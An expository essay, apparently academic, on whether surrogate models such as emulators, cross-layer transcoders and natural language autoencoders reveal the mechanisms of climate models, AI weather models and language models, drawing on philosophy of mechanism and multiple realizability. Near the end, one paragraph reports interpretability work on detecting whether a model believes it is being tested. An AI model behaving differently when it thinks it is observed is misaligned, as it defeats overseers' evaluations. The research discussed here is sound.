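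A surrogate meant only to predict a neural network's outputs can compute them in any way, but if the purpose is to find out which intermediate states the network passes through, how the surrogate computes its outputs matters too. Adequacy for purpose therefore does not support the idea that prediction is always enough.

Parker describes several kinds of evidence that a model is adequate for a purpose. One is how the model is built. A climate model with no moving ocean can't be adequate for studying how ocean currents will change, whatever its other results. Another is a direct test, in which people use the model for its purpose on a sample of occasions and count the successes. Where that is impossible, they use indirect tests. To check a model of how radioactive material would spread after a reactor accident, for example, researchers test it on other materials in other places. If those places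 are flat and the reactor stands among hills, a good result supports the model only weakly.

Climate scientists already judge their models by whether they are adequate for a particular purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) recounts how they gave some CMIP6 models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but kept them for certain other variables. This is harder when the people who make a model or dataset don't know how others will use it. Wallis (2026) argues this in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* for microbiome research, where the people who generate data often aren't the ones who use them. A group that trained transcoders and released them for general use would face the same difficulty.

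### Emulators that learn from data

Schmidt and colleagues apply Parker's view to emulators built with machine learning, which have many more parameters than a Gaussian process and are harder to inspect. They complain that developers often compete on benchmarks and treat the best average score as a sign of general usefulness. A model that produces daily wind speeds may score well and still be useless for forecasting wind power, which depends on changes within the day. Schmidt and colleagues looked at 60 papers that cited ACE2, an emulator of the atmosphere, and found only two that used it to answer a practical question.

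They advise developers to name the scientific task first and then choose tests that suit it. They also name tasks for which current emulators are weak. One is asking what would have happened under different conditions, because researchers can switch off a component of a physical simulator, but the emulator may have no matching component. Another is projecting a changed climate, because the emulators don't explicitly represent feedbacks such as the extra sunlight that the sea absorbs once its ice has melted.

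*An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) shows that a model that can forecast the weather may not be ready for another task. The study asked whether four AI weather models could help decide where to put new satellites and instruments. Partway through a 60-day forecast, the researchers gave each model perfect values for one variable, such as temperature or wind, and checked whether its other variables improved, as they would in the real atmosphere. Two of the models spread the correction realistically, even in the tropics, where scientists had long assumed that this mostly fails. The other two need more development before anyone can trust them for this job.

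Beucler and colleagues also want tests on conditions outside the training data. They cite studies in which AI weather models did worse than physical models on record-breaking extremes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports the opposite for probabilistic models and heat, so the evidence doesn't support a single conclusion about all AI models and all extremes.

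### A forecast by other equations

AI weather models learn mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical forecasting model. The physical model simulates how the atmosphere changes by solving equations for wind, temperature and pressure. A network that forecasts ERA5 well might have learned those equations or some other way to make the forecasts.

Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, propose that the networks do solve physical equations, though perhaps different ones. They studied GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, and Aurora, from Microsoft, among other models. GraphCast first converts the weather around each point of a mesh into a list of 512 numbers. Its layers update these lists, and a final stage converts them back into weather. Craig and colleagues suggest treating each list as the position of a particle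 in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. The layers move the particles, and the hypothesis is that they move by gradient flow, always downhill on a learned quantity that the researchers call free energy. In symbols,

dz/ds = −∇F(z)

where z holds the particles' positions, F is the free energy and s measures progress through the layers. No such particles appear in a conventional forecasting model.

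Their evidence is suggestive. Networks with different designs represent the atmosphere in similar ways, as measured by a score that compares how two networks arrange the same inputs. GraphCast and Aurora also change large weather patterns in their early layers and smaller ones in later layers, which gradient flow would explain.

Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, followed this up by training a simple linear conversion for the state after each layer of a network, so that the network's own final stage could turn that unfinished state into a weather map. In GraphCast, the changes to a mid-level pressure pattern became steadily finer through the layers, with their average wavenumber rising from 13 to 71. Aurora and a third network, ArchesWeather, also moved from coarse to fine, though less smoothly.

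A physical model's intermediate states are the weather at earlier moments, whereas the maps decoded from these networks look like rough drafts of a forecast for a single moment. Some of that resemblance comes from the method, since Beylich and colleagues trained each conversion to reproduce the network's final state. Their results are also weak evidence for gradient flow specifically. They point out that most atmospheric variation is at large scales, so one would expect a network trained to reduce its error to adjust those scales first. They leave open whether AI weather models interpolate between past situations, solve the known equations implicitly, or have found a new representation of the physics.

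Stronger evidence that the networks don't simply reproduce the known equations comes from *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026). In a physical model, tiny differences in the starting state grow very fast, and the smaller they are, the faster they grow at first. The researchers found that AI weather models trained in the usual way lack this butterfly effect. They also trained networks to run the weather backwards, and one trained on ERA5 predicted the past skilfully for 6.5 days. Solving the physical equations in reverse fails because small errors grow too quickly.

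They then looked at Pangu-Weather, which has separate networks for different time steps. With 24-hour steps, its forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days, and differences grew slowly. With one-hour steps, the differences grew much more like those in a physical model, and the skilful range fell to 2.0 days. They found the same trade-off in a small mathematical system where they controlled the training data. Networks trained on every variable at the finest time step had forecast errors about seven times larger than those trained on only the large, slow variables, but behaved more like the true equations. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, coarse data let a network learn how small, fast motions affect large ones without also learning how quickly errors in the small motions spread. The less faithful network can therefore be better for forecasting, but it would be a poor substitute in a study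 of how errors spread through the atmosphere.

### From simulators to neural networks

Much of this applies to surrogates of neural networks. A surrogate can match a network's outputs well even when it has faults, because the faults can cancel, and the test inputs must cover the intended use. If the purpose is to predict the network's outputs, a researcher could apply the diagnostics of Bastos and O'Hagan directly, provided that the surrogate's predictions come with uncertainty estimates. Those of decision trees and transcoders usually don't. Researchers can also test how outputs respond to small changes in inputs, and they already compare the gradients of AI weather models with those of physical models.

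People want to learn different things from a simulator's emulator and a network's surrogate. People wrote the simulator's equations, and anyone who wonders why a simulated storm turned north can read the code or rerun it with a component switched off. The emulator only has to save time, so it doesn't matter that a Gaussian process has no steps that match the simulator's. A surrogate used to explain a network has to reveal steps that nobody wrote down, and a Gaussian process emulator of a language model could pass every diagnostic without revealing any of them.

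Researchers can inspect every part of a neural network, whereas hydrologists cannot examine all the rock under Yucca Mountain, the proposed site for US nuclear waste. The part of Oreskes and colleagues' argument that depends on open systems therefore mostly does not apply to networks, but their point that different models can produce the same output still applies.

An engineer who doubts an emulator can test its adequacy directly by running the simulator at the doubtful input and comparing the answers. A researcher who doubts a surrogate's account of a network's procedure is at a disadvantage, because there is no known procedure to compare it with. Researchers usually test the method instead on small networks whose steps are known because someone designed them. In Parker's terms this is an indirect test, like checking the reactor model on flat ground. Success on a network built to add a few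 numbers gives only limited support to an account of a language model with billions of weights.

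## The view that the surrogate's parts must correspond to the network's parts

Many philosophers of neuroscience, and many researchers who study the internals of neural networks, think a model explains a system only if the model's parts represent parts of the system and its equations represent what those parts do to one another. A Gaussian process emulator cannot meet this standard.

### The mapping requirement

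The philosophers Kaplan and Craver stated this view for models of the brain in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). Their model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M, is that the variables in the model must correspond to components, activities or organizational features of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon, and the dependencies between those variables must correspond to causal relations between the components.

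One of Kaplan and Craver's cases is the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of how people move two fingers at once. When people wag their index fingers from side to side in parallel and gradually speed up, they switch abruptly to moving them in mirror image. The model predicts this switch from an equation for the relative phase, which is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. Kaplan and Craver argue that the equation describes the switch but doesn't explain it, because relative phase is a property of the fingers' movement and no term in the equation stands for a part of the nervous system.

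A model can meet this requirement to a greater or lesser degree. The philosopher Lauren Ross, who argues against the requirement, quotes Kaplan and Craver's claim that models "carry explanatory force to the extent, and only to the extent" that they reveal some of the causal structure behind the phenomenon. On this view, a sketch with a few correct parts explains a little, and adding correct detail makes it explain more.

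By this standard, the summing loop explains a network that adds one number per layer, and the formula does not. For a surrogate of a language model, the researcher has to find a network state that corresponds to each of the surrogate's features and show that changing this state has the effects the surrogate's connections imply.

### Building a cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built the best-known surrogate of this kind. Their targets were a small 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Each layer of such models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which uses a large set of neurons to process each token separately. Many of these neurons respond to several unrelated things, so it is hard to say what any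 one of them represents.

A cross-layer transcoder replaces the neurons with many more features, only a few of which are active at once. Sparse autoencoders, an older tool, also produce features, but *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* explains that they reconstruct a network's activations instead of imitating a step of its computation.

The transcoder's encoder calculates how active each feature is. At layer ℓ,

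a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

where x(ℓ) is the residual stream, E(ℓ) is a table of learned weights with one row per feature, and JumpReLU turns any total below a threshold into zero and leaves larger totals unchanged. The decoder then predicts the MLP's output:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here D(k→ℓ) holds the weights with which the features at layer k write to layer ℓ. An ordinary, per-layer transcoder has only the last term.

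A hypothetical network has two layers, and each MLP outputs a single number. A transcoder feature at layer 1 has an activation of 2 and writes 0.5 per unit of activation to layer 1 and 1.5 to layer 2. A feature at layer 2 has an activation of 1 and writes 1 per unit to layer 2. The transcoder then predicts an MLP output of 2 × 0.5 = 1 at layer 1 and 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4 at layer 2.

Training minimizes the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared gap between predicted and actual MLP outputs, added up over the layers:

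Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

If the actual outputs in the example are 1.2 and 4.1, this loss is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The sparsity loss keeps down the number of active features:

λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ(ℓ)‖ · aᵢ(ℓ))

where aᵢ(ℓ) is the activation of feature i at layer ℓ, dᵢ(ℓ) lists all the weights with which that feature writes, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The function tanh is 0 at 0 and levels off at 1. An inactive feature therefore costs nothing and a strongly active one costs about λ, so the loss roughly counts the active features.

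The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and its error was 21.7%.

Neither loss refers to the neurons inside the MLP, so training does not tie a feature to any particular part of the network. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might use different mechanisms from the network's. They hope to reduce this risk by training on varied text and matching every layer, not only the final output. However, Anthropic researchers have built toy examples in which a transcoder matches intermediate states and still uses a different mechanism.

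Allowing features to write to later layers makes explanations shorter but the mapping to the network's parts somewhat less faithful. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features at layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues note that the network may have Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other layer after layer. If so, the shorter account is easier to read but gets the causal relations wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a toy-network study that Lange worked on, reports that the sparsity loss can even encourage such shortcuts.

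### Swapping the transcoder into the network

To run the replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues feed a prompt through the original network but replace each MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction. The attention layers work as usual. After the first replacement, the transcoder's inputs include its own earlier errors. It wasn't trained on such inputs, so the errors can build up from layer to layer.

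The largest replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. These were short passages from a public collection of text. To leave out "boring" tokens, Ameisen and colleagues kept only passages where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The match rate on ordinary text would probably be higher than 50%, because when a network is almost certain of the next token, a replacement can make sizeable errors and still choose the same one.

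*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reported much better results on other networks, but its test is hard to compare with this one. Its replacement for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time, on sets of 50 prompts for each stage of the task. The study concludes that poor transcoders cannot explain why it found no circuits of a certain kind in that model. That conclusion is too strong, because a transcoder can match the original's next tokens while missing a circuit.

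How well a network performs with transcoders also depends on how much of it they replace. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tested an image-recognition network. The network performed almost as well as before when transcoders replaced only its late layers, but worse when they replaced every layer for every part of the image.

### A match that is true by construction

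Because the full replacement so often disagrees with the original network, Ameisen and colleagues base their explanations on a local replacement model, which they build separately for each prompt. They run the original network on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the numbers by which it divides its activations to keep them in a normal range. They hold these values fixed in the local model. At every layer and token, they also add an error term, y − ŷ, which is whatever the transcoder got wrong.

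The local replacement model exactly matches the original's outputs and activations on that prompt because ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y for any prediction ŷ. In the two-layer example, error terms of 0.2 and 0.1 bring the predictions of 1 and 4 up to 1.2 and 4.1. A transcoder whose features never became active would also produce an exact match, with error terms of 1.2 and 4.1. The exact match is therefore no evidence of a shared mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues make the same point and compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

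Holding attention fixed makes the connections between features simple. The direct effect of feature s on feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is a weight that stays constant for the prompt. A diagram of these effects, from the words of the prompt to the output, is an attribution graph. Error terms appear in it as nodes with no inputs, and an explanation that reaches one can go no further back. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and they could not trace why Haiku refused.

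The replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that traces back through features to the prompt rather than to error nodes. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", where the next word is "telephone", the score was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports scores of about 0.8 for openly available cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Higher scores are better, but researchers calculate them from the surrogate's own connections, so they can't establish that the target has the same connections.

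The graphs also leave out how the attention patterns arose, so that part of the mechanism has no counterpart in the surrogate. For example, Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, where option B was 1945. The graph traced this answer to features that respond to the tokens after "(B)", but it did not show how Haiku identified 1945 as the right answer, because that step ran through attention.

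### What perturbations test

Changing the network's state reveals the difference between a good transcoder and the useless one. The original MLPs respond to the change, and a good transcoder's features should respond similarly. The error terms stay fixed, so a model whose predictions consist entirely of error terms would not respond at all. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about features on a six-level scale, and for the strongest claims they require researchers to intervene on the feature and measure how behaviour changes.

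Suppose an attribution graph shows feature A activating feature B, B activating C, and C making a certain token more likely. To test this, researchers reduce A's activation and calculate how the MLP outputs would change up to a chosen layer. They fix those outputs at the new values and run the original network from there, with its attention patterns still frozen.

B's response is a weak test. If A has an activation of 2 and its connection to B has a weight of 3, A contributes 6 to B's total, and setting A to zero removes 6. When the chosen layer is the one where B reads its input, the change can't reach B any other way, so the experiment just repeats the calculation behind the graph. Ameisen and colleagues say this effect comes "for free". The effects on C and the final token are informative because they depend on the original network's own MLPs.

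In one experiment on 20 prompts, the researchers removed each graph's features one at a time and measured how much the later features changed. The graph's predictions and the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean the same ordering by size. This is fairly good agreement, but the comparison ignored whether each effect was an increase or a decrease, and some of the effects it counted were probably direct ones, for which agreement is automatic.

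A broader experiment made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, then compared how their internal states shifted. One layer after the change, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so they pointed about 37 degrees apart. The normalized squared error was about 0.4. At that angle, even a prediction of the ideal length would have an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so nearly all of the error at that layer comes from the shift's direction, not its size.

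The discrepancies grew a great deal over further layers. The direction got gradually worse, and the size could be badly wrong, especially for larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is partly because the local model doesn't rescale its activations as the original does. They conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate only "at a very coarse level". The experiment supports claims about single steps better than claims about long chains, although a perturbation test has most to add for long chains.

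Testing features one at a time is also of limited use. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that removing a single feature of a cross-layer transcoder usually had no effect, apparently because other features compensated. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had an effect when removed. Researchers therefore tend to change groups of related features together.

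### From Austin to Sacramento

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used such groups to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Haiku might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. The attribution graph contained both the two-step route and a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

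Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before they tested anything. They then inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals.

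Next they replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt to find out which features represent California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku output "Sacramento".

This result goes beyond the graph because Haiku's own later layers turned the surrogate's pattern for California into the name of the right city. If Haiku had only a memorized link from Dallas to Austin, changing the state should not have had that effect.

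The interventions were strong, however. Ameisen and colleagues report that they often have to set features well below zero or far above their usual level to change an output. They also typically try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. Interventions this strong may make the network do things it doesn't do on ordinary prompts. The swap is good evidence that Haiku can get from a state to its capital, but the inhibition tests are better evidence that it did so for Dallas.

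Arithmetic allows a more exact test. Haiku correctly completes "36+59=" with 95, and the graph had separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then give 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but Haiku answered 91. Only the last digit changed in both cases, as the graph predicted, but the assumption that Haiku doubles the remaining digit predicted the new last digit only in the first.

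Several groups have built their own versions of the method and reproduced many of the original findings, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

### Features that belong to the surrogate

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat the Dallas experiment as the best standard available but still see a problem with it. They agree that the test is partly independent of the surrogate, because researchers read the effect from Haiku's own answer. A surrogate that misrepresented Haiku would tend to predict effects that failed to appear. But the features that researchers manipulate still belong to the transcoder, so Šekrst and Geld describe the problem as "reduced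 and not removed". They compare a replacement model to a model organism in biology, such as a mouse that researchers study to learn about people.

Šekrst and Geld also write that a cross-layer transcoder counts as faithful if its outputs match the original's, which is unfair to Ameisen and colleagues, who compare every layer and test responses to changes. Šekrst and Geld's narrower criticism still holds. When researchers activate "California", they change numbers inside Haiku and its answer changes, so they are intervening on the network itself. But the transcoder's training determined which numbers to change and by how much. A different transcoder might divide up the same activity in another way, and we can't tell from Haiku's answer which division matches its parts.

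One way around this criticism is to do without the trained surrogate. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits using a network's own neurons. About a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control how a language model matched verbs to their subjects. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, they found small sets of neurons for separate steps, such as going from the city to the state, and could change the model's answer by manipulating them. The manipulated parts belong to the target network, although researchers still have to show that they have labelled them correctly.

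Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, checked which transcoder features correspond to a neuron. They counted a feature as a match if its input and output weights both closely resembled those of the same neuron. In the late layers of Gemma models, between 6% and 37% of the features matched, depending on model size. The matching features were active much more often than the others and accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations.

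The features that didn't match a neuron corresponded much less closely to the network. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobian of an MLP in Gemma 3 4B with that of its transcoder and found a similarity of about 0.3. The neuron-matched features alone gave the same similarity, while the others gave only about 0.05. They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Of the about 256,000 features in each transcoder, about 20,400 reappeared in the other, and 12,600 of those matched a neuron.

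Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested neurons as a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues had found that keeping only the most active neurons worked much worse than using a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski added a single trained linear correction, and the neurons then predicted the original model's output probabilities better than transcoders did. The neurons still reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately, so some of what a transcoder learns to reduce its reconstruction error seems to make little difference to what the network does.

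An unmatched feature isn't necessarily an artefact. On a prompt that asks for a translation of the Russian word for "red", Gemma used three neurons that each respond to several things. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons picked out "red" more cleanly. Under Kaplan and Craver's requirement, a component can consist of several neurons, but the researcher has to show that the network uses them as a unit. Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure that it does. Most of their results concern per-layer transcoders. In a preliminary check of two cross-layer transcoders, the features that wrote more to later layers resembled neurons less, which suggests that the connections to later layers may not be the network's own.

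### Natural language autoencoders

Šekrst and Geld's main criticism concerns natural language autoencoders, which replace features with English sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2026. One copy of the target model, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes four or five short fragments about it. Another copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from this description. The researchers train both copies to minimize the squared distance between the original and recovered activations.

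For three Claude models, the recovered activations accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. The descriptions are in fluent English partly because the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude, then penalized it for moving too far from that style. The reconstruction objective alone doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true.

Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description that lists words a state responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is choosing to put bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to recover the right activation from the listed words alone. Someone could then delete the claim about softening bad news, or replace it with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class, and the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the recovered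 activation. In Kaplan and Craver's terms, a good score is evidence that the description picks out a component, but not that it gets the causal relations right.

An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fits this argument. They removed individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did more damage than removing false ones, but removing false claims related to the text did more damage than removing unrelated false ones. A false claim can therefore improve the reconstruction if it is close enough to the truth. The trends were noisy. All the claims were also about the text the model had read, so the experiment doesn't show how claims about what the model was doing affect the score.

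Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise people to look for recurring themes in the descriptions and check them by other means, rather than rely on reconstruction alone. In one case, the descriptions suggested that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed both versions, and used the difference between the reconstructions to alter Claude's state. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld propose making such checks routine. If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, researchers can apply the change to the model and see whether it behaves as it should if the claim is true.

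Such checks are hardest for the claims that matter most for safety, such as whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tests with ordinary use, made test prompts more realistic, and steered the model towards and away from apparent awareness of being tested. Their measure moved as expected each time. Šekrst and Geld reply that it would have moved the same way if it tracked only how artificial a prompt looked.

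## The view that one function can have many mechanisms

Many philosophers of mind think we can learn little about a system's parts from what the system does, because very different mechanisms can carry out the same function. They call this multiple realizability, and they call each mechanism a realization of the function. If they are right, a surrogate can do exactly what a network does and still have parts that correspond to nothing in the network.

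### Pain in people and octopuses

Hilary Putnam brought this idea into the philosophy of mind as an argument against the theory that every mental state is a particular state of the brain. In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), he pointed out that a defender of the theory would have to find a physical and chemical state that occurs in mammals, reptiles and octopuses whenever they are in pain but could never occur in a creature incapable of pain. The theory also covers every other mental state, so it is false if even one of them, such as hunger, has a different chemical basis in a mammal than in an octopus.

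Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state, which we identify by its causes and effects. He described an organism with a table that gives the probability of each next state and each movement, given the current state and sensory inputs. Creatures with very different brains can fit the same table, just as a thermostat with a bending metal strip and one with a chip can both switch the heating on when a room gets cold.

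Putnam thought that similar behaviour is some reason to suspect a similar functional organization and "a much weaker reason" to suspect similar physical details. The weakness of the second inference is not a problem for people who study surrogates, since nobody expects a decision tree to contain a network's weights. They want to infer the organization, meaning the intermediate states and the steps between them. But Putnam later went further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, he argued in 1988 that two systems can share a mental state without being in the same computational state. This argument also covers the loop and the formula, which compute the same sum through different states.

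Matching outputs are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism when more mechanisms could produce those outputs. Suppose a surrogate and its target could each have any of 100 mechanisms, all equally likely. Before anyone compares outputs, the chance that they share a mechanism is 1 in 100. If 20 of the mechanisms would produce the target's outputs, a perfect match raises the chance to 1 in 20. If only two would, it rises to 1 in 2. In practice, training makes some mechanisms more likely than others, but the number of alternatives still matters.

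### Money and its exceptions

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from minds to any science other than physics. One of his examples is Gresham's law, the economic rule that bad money drives out good. People can exchange money by handing over wampum (shell beads) or dollar bills, or by signing a cheque. Every such exchange is a physical event, but a physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unrelated things joined by "or", and economists can state Gresham's law without that list. Fodor thought that psychology and neurology are probably related in the same way, and that a nervous system may produce one psychological result by many neurological means.

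Fodor also used this picture to explain why the laws of such sciences have exceptions. Write such a law as

S₁ → S₂

and suppose that S₁ can occur as any of the physical states P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ. Most of these lead, by physical laws of their own, to some physical state that counts as S₂. If one of them doesn't, the higher-level law fails whenever S₁ occurs in that form, although no physical law has failed. The exception has an explanation, but only at the lower level.

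The two summing programs can have exceptions of this kind. Suppose they run on a computer that stores each number in eight bits, so it can hold 0 to 255 and wraps around to 0 after 255. Both programs are right up to n = 15, so comparing them only that far would show no difference. The loop stays correct until n = 23, when the sum itself passes 255. The formula fails at n = 16, where it returns 8 instead of 136, because the computer stores 16 × 17 = 272 as 16 before halving it. That error is the first evidence that the programs use different procedures. Researchers who discard a network's unusual errors before fitting a surrogate may therefore lose the outputs that reveal most about its mechanism.

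### Weak and strong equivalence

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn showed in 1984 how well we can predict people's behavior while ignoring its mechanisms. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, rushes to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. Almost anyone can predict that the next digit will be 1. A physiologist who recorded the nerve signals and muscle contractions would miss the general rule behind this prediction, because people can learn the emergency number, notice an accident and press a key in countless physical ways.

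But Pylyshyn thought that a model of the mind should do more than predict behaviour. It should also be strongly equivalent to the mind, meaning that both use the same procedure. He accepted indirect evidence for this, such as how time or effort grows with the size of a problem. If someone doing the sum in their head takes a little longer for each extra number, that counts in favour of the loop.

Researchers can learn little from timing a standard neural network, because it performs the same number of multiplications whether n is 4 or 400. Errors can be more useful. A ten-layer network that adds one number per layer can add only ten numbers, so it should start to make errors at n = 11. A network that computes the formula need not fail there. If a surrogate built on the formula matches a network up to n = 10 and then gives right answers where the network gives wrong ones, researchers have good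 evidence that the two use different procedures. If a surrogate made the same errors as the network, that would be weaker evidence that their procedures are the same, because a surrogate trained on the wrong answers could learn to reproduce them by a different procedure.

### Twenty million model circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a small circuit from the crustacean nervous system to see how many mechanisms one function can have. The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts one after another. In the model, a pacemaker repeatedly inhibits two other neurons, which fire once the inhibition wears off, one sooner than the other.

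The model has three neurons and seven synapses, the connections through which neurons affect each other. The researchers used five versions of the pacemaker, five of the second neuron and six of the third. They gave four of the synapses five possible strengths each and the other three six, from no connection at all to one strong enough to control the receiving neuron. The number of combinations is

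5⁶ × 6⁴ = 15,625 × 1,296 = 20,250,000

and they simulated every one.

About 20% of the circuits, or 4,047,375, fired their bursts in the right order, with a pause after the pacemaker's burst. Prinz and colleagues then compared these rhythms with recordings from 99 lobsters. They measured 15 features, such as the length of each burst, and kept a circuit only if every feature fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

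The survivors included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses ranged over every strength tested, from zero to the maximum. Matching the rhythm fairly closely determined only the strength of the synapse from the second neuron to the third, which was almost always weak, as it is in real animals. Prinz and colleagues also picked three circuits, one fast, one medium and one slow, and looked for others within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found groups of 534, 633 and 207 circuits, in which most synapses still varied over the full range. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, which uses newer models of the same circuit, reports a similar spread. Its circuits all started and stopped their bursts in the same order, yet seven of their 15 parameters covered more than 94% of the allowed range.

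These circuits are models, and those of real lobsters may vary less. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether animals build their circuits from such different parts, and whether a database of simulations can settle the matter. Prinz and colleagues note that real circuits must keep working when chemicals in the nervous system alter the neurons and synapses. Adding this requirement, they say, could rule out many of their 452,516 models. This is a reason to compare a surrogate with its target under several conditions rather than measure one behaviour ever more precisely.

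### Which differences count

The lobster circuits had different numbers, but they may not have had different mechanisms. Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that two systems are different realizations of a function only if they differ in ways that are causally relevant to performing it. A steel waiter's corkscrew and an aluminium one pull a cork in the same way, so by this test they are not different realizations. *New Hope for Non-Reductive Physicalism* gives a better example of different realizations, a waiter's corkscrew and a rack-and-pinion one, whose parts are arranged differently.

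By this standard, many of the lobster circuits may share a mechanism, like the steel and aluminium corkscrews. In all of them, a pacemaker inhibits two neurons that fire when they recover. Some circuits lacked a connection that others had, which is a better candidate for a difference in mechanism. Similarly, reordering the neurons in a layer of a neural network, along with their weights, changes the network's weight settings but not its mechanism. Counting the weight settings that give the same outputs therefore greatly overstates the number of mechanisms.

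Shapiro also thought that his condition created a dilemma for people who rely on multiple realizability. If all the realizations share the causal feature that lets them perform the function, scientists can reduce the function to that feature. If they share no such feature, there may be little to say about them as a group except that they perform the function. Rosenberg (2001) replies that Shapiro overlooks the source of multiple realization in nature, which produces causally relevant differences. Something similar may be true of trained networks. Training usually rewards the right output however the network produced it, and small networks have learned modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face) in more than one way.

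Polger and Shapiro (2016) examined the evidence from the cognitive sciences and concluded that multiple realization is less general there than most philosophers assume. The way neuroscientists work gives this view some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaegwon Kim and John Bickle stress that neuroscientists design experiments and interpret results on the assumption that different species share mechanisms. If mechanisms varied as freely as Putnam's argument suggests, it would be surprising that researchers learn so much about people from other animals. This objection weakens the claim that a surrogate probably has a different mechanism from the network's, but it doesn't show that any particular surrogate has the same one.

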